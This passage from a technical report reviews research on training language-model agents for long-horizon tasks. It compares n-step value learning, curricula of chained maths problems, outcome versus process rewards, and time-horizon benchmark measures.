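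The second example needs no hidden information. At each step, a greedy action earns 1 and a patient one earns 0, but even one greedy action triggers a large penalty at the end. With H = 10 and a penalty of 100, a policy that is always greedy earns 11 before the penalty and −89 overall, while the patient policy earns 0. A learner that counts only the rewards within its segment wrongly prefers the greedy policy, and more data would reinforce this error.

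Nidadala and Guthi call a problem H-sufficient if segments of length H contain enough information to identify the optimal policy. The requirement is reasonable, but their examples do not show that n-step methods in general lack this information. An n-step target normally ends with an estimate of the value of the state n steps later. If the states record the earlier choice and the data include the first action, this estimate carries the final reward back from segment to segment. SHARSA's value function learns this way. The objection therefore applies to learners that use nothing beyond the segment, or whose inputs leave out something that matters later. Nidadala and Guthi do not dispute Park and colleagues' results, but warn that benchmark success may reflect tasks where short segments happen to be enough.

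### Varying only the length of a language model's task

A language model working as an agent may take dozens of actions, such as clicking links or running programs, before a checker decides whether it has succeeded. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, ICML 2026) studies how the number of actions affects training. The researchers built tasks with the same rules and the same kind of reasoning that differed only in how many actions a solution takes.

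The tasks were Sudoku, Rush Hour (a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way) and web navigation. According to labindex's *horizon length*, a summary of the study, the main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the number of empty cells determined how long each Sudoku task was.

Longer tasks alone made training severely unstable, and in some cases performance collapsed. Kim and colleagues attribute this to both exploration and credit assignment.

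Sudoku is an imperfect test of length, because a grid with more empty cells also has fewer clues and may need harder deductions. Macro-actions allow a cleaner comparison because they change only the number of turns and keep the puzzle the same. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that bundling several steps into one action made training more stable and improved performance, as did dividing the goal into subgoals. According to labindex's summary, lengthening the tasks again during training eventually caused a collapse.

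Macro-actions may help here for a different reason than on the lock. A model that fills each of 40 cells correctly 98% of the time completes the grid in 45% of attempts, whether it fills one cell per turn or five. Unless bundling also makes the model more accurate, it can help only by leaving fewer turns in which something else can go wrong and fewer actions among which to divide the credit.

### From short tasks to longer ones

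Kim and colleagues also found that models trained with shorter horizons did better on longer versions of the tasks, an effect they call horizon generalisation. This is partly unsurprising in Sudoku, because a model that correctly fills 20 of 40 empty cells is left with a puzzle with 20 empty cells, a size it may have trained on.

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a more general explanation for agents that must reach a goal. They call a policy invariant to planning if it takes the same action towards a distant goal as towards a waypoint on the way there. Suppose such a policy can reach any goal up to ten steps away. For a goal 20 steps away, it acts as if heading for the midpoint, which it can reach. By the same argument, it can then reach goals 40 steps away, and so on. Myers and colleagues prove that this kind of generalisation is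 possible under some assumptions, but ordinary training does not guarantee it.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) provides a counterexample. After fine-tuning on correct solutions to four-step tasks, Qwen3-1.7B completed every four-step task in the test, but only 25% of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. This was supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and the longer tasks also produced more intermediate material for the model to keep track of.

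### Training on chains of short problems

If transfer from short tasks is unreliable, a trainer can lengthen the tasks gradually. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by linking short ones from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school maths questions. The answer to one question supplies a number in the next. For example, one answer might be the number of pages in a letter, and the next question might ask how many such pages someone writes in a year. The model gets a reward only if the final answer is correct.

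They trained Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct in five stages, first on single questions, then on chains of two, and so on up to five. The table compares its percentage accuracy on test-set chains with that of three other methods using the same amount of computing power.

| Training | 1 question | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single questions only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
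| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| All lengths mixed from the start | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gradually longer chains | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

The first row shows again that multiplying the success rates of single steps does not predict success on a chain. If errors were independent, 82.8% accuracy on single questions would give 68.5% on chains of two, but the measured accuracy was 35.1%. Training on single questions hardly changed this. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results.

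Each stage also prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to three questions raised its accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%, so more than twice as many attempts earned a reward when training on chains of four began.

In their theoretical model, when reward comes only for a fully correct chain, the strength of the learning signal relative to its noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the probability of success. If a model starts with an 80% chance of getting each step right, it completes a 50-step chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If earlier stages of training have already raised its chance of getting the first 49 steps right to 50%, it completes the whole chain in 40% of attempts. With gradual training, the number of attempts needed therefore grows polynomially with the chain's length instead of exponentially. The proof assumes that each depth has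 its own parameters and that the model does not forget earlier steps, so it is a simplified account of how real networks learn.

The poor result for mixed lengths is puzzling, because that model also trained on short chains. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) cites a theoretical result that training on a mixture of difficulties can help a model progress from easier tasks to harder ones. In the *h1* experiment, however, the model did worse on chains of two or more after mixed training than with no training, so something may have gone wrong with that run.

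*R-Horizon* (2025) also links existing problems into longer ones for training with verified rewards. *KLong* (2026) first fine-tunes a model on pieces of long recorded solutions, then uses reinforcement learning with progressively longer time limits.

The gains in *h1* extended to problems that were not built as chains. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after ordinary training on single questions. The exam has 30 problems, so the rise to 10.5% means about one and a half more correct answers.

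The model receives only a final reward, but this method needs more information than a single long task provides. The trainer must be able to check the answer at every intermediate length, which is easy here because each short question came with its own answer. The equivalent on DeepSea would be to put the treasure in the second row, then the third, and so on down the diagonal, which would reveal the route.

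### When the starting model almost never succeeds

Most language models start this stage of training with a good policy, learned from text. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses how much the training depends on that starting policy. In the paper's setting, a language model writes a response of N tokens, choosing each from k possible tokens, and exactly one response is correct. An outcome reward checks the finished response, while a process reward checks after every token whether the response is correct so far.

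If the starting model gives the correct response with probability α, the number of outcome checks needed to reduce the error to ε grows as 1/α + 1/ε, ignoring logarithms and a factor for how clearly the right tokens stand out. For the policy that is right 90% of the time at each of 50 steps, 1/α is 194. For a model that does no better than chance, 1/α is kᴺ, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the number of positions. With two tokens and 50 positions, that is about 10¹⁵. In the worst case, no training method can avoid this exponential growth. With process rewards, the number of checks grows only in proportion to N, or at worst to N times k. The lock and the stepwise task at the start of this report differ in the same way.

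Two models with the same average success rate can differ in how much they can learn from outcome rewards. Suppose one model solves each prompt once in 100 tries, while another always solves one prompt in 100 and never solves the rest. Both succeed 1% of the time. The first can learn from outcome rewards on every prompt, but the second gets no useful signal on the prompts it fails. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu therefore base their bounds on how the chance of success varies across prompts. In their experiments, on prompts where the success rate started near 0, outcome rewards left it at 0, while process rewards raised it. Their theory covers only models that learn a linear layer on top of fixed features.

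*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on real language models, which had to produce a particular film quotation. When only the complete quotation was rewarded, Qwen2-7B started with a success rate of about 3.5%, made no progress for about 40 training steps, and then learned the task. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it.

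These results don't establish a general threshold between 0.5% and 3.5%, because the two models differ in more than their starting success rates and the outcome also depends on the number of attempts. In a group of 32 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 68% at a rate of 3.5% and 15% at 0.5%. The smaller model might have learned with a longer run or larger groups.

Clay and colleagues also tried a dense reward based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. They conclude that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first. However, the trainer must already have the correct text to compute this reward. For a maths problem, they used another language model to give partial credit for five known parts of the solution. They could do this accurately because they were working with a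 single problem.

For an agent on the web, nobody has such a list in advance. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) uses a model to generate subgoals, which then shape the reward during training. The paper also raises the question of where subgoals come from and how reliable they are. A subgoal such as "open the order history" is useful only if the task requires it and the checker can detect when the agent has completed it.

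Motwani and colleagues claim that gradual training can teach a model new abilities even when it rewards only the final answer. They gave each model 128 attempts at chains of six to eight questions, longer than any in training. The model trained on longer chains solved far more of them than the original did. This result is compatible with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's, because each stage of training makes success more likely before the next one begins. But it doesn't show that the original model had no chance of solving the chains it failed. A model that solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts on average would solve it in only about 12% of tests with 128 attempts.

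A model that starts with good coverage, meaning that it gives good responses a reasonable probability, can lose that coverage during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* proves that this can happen with a policy-gradient method even while the average reward rises, and gives conditions under which the updates preserve coverage.

### The length of task a finished model can complete

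These experiments concern training. Benchmarks of AI agents often report a different measure with a similar name, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a finished model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, uses "long-horizon" to describe tasks that require many steps. It distinguishes this from how much text a model can process at once and from whether the model remembers information between sessions.

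*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that a small improvement in accuracy can greatly increase the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. If errors are independent, a model that is right 99% of the time at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, which rises to 693 steps at 99.9%. The study gives models the necessary knowledge and a plan, so it measures only how reliably they carry out the plan.

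A longer time horizon therefore doesn't show how the model learned. Its developers may have used long tasks with a single reward at the end, but they may also have used short tasks, step-by-step rewards or examples of correct work. The time a task takes a person also doesn't determine how many decisions lie between an agent's action and its reward. An agent might finish an hour of human work by running one program, or it might need hundreds of actions.
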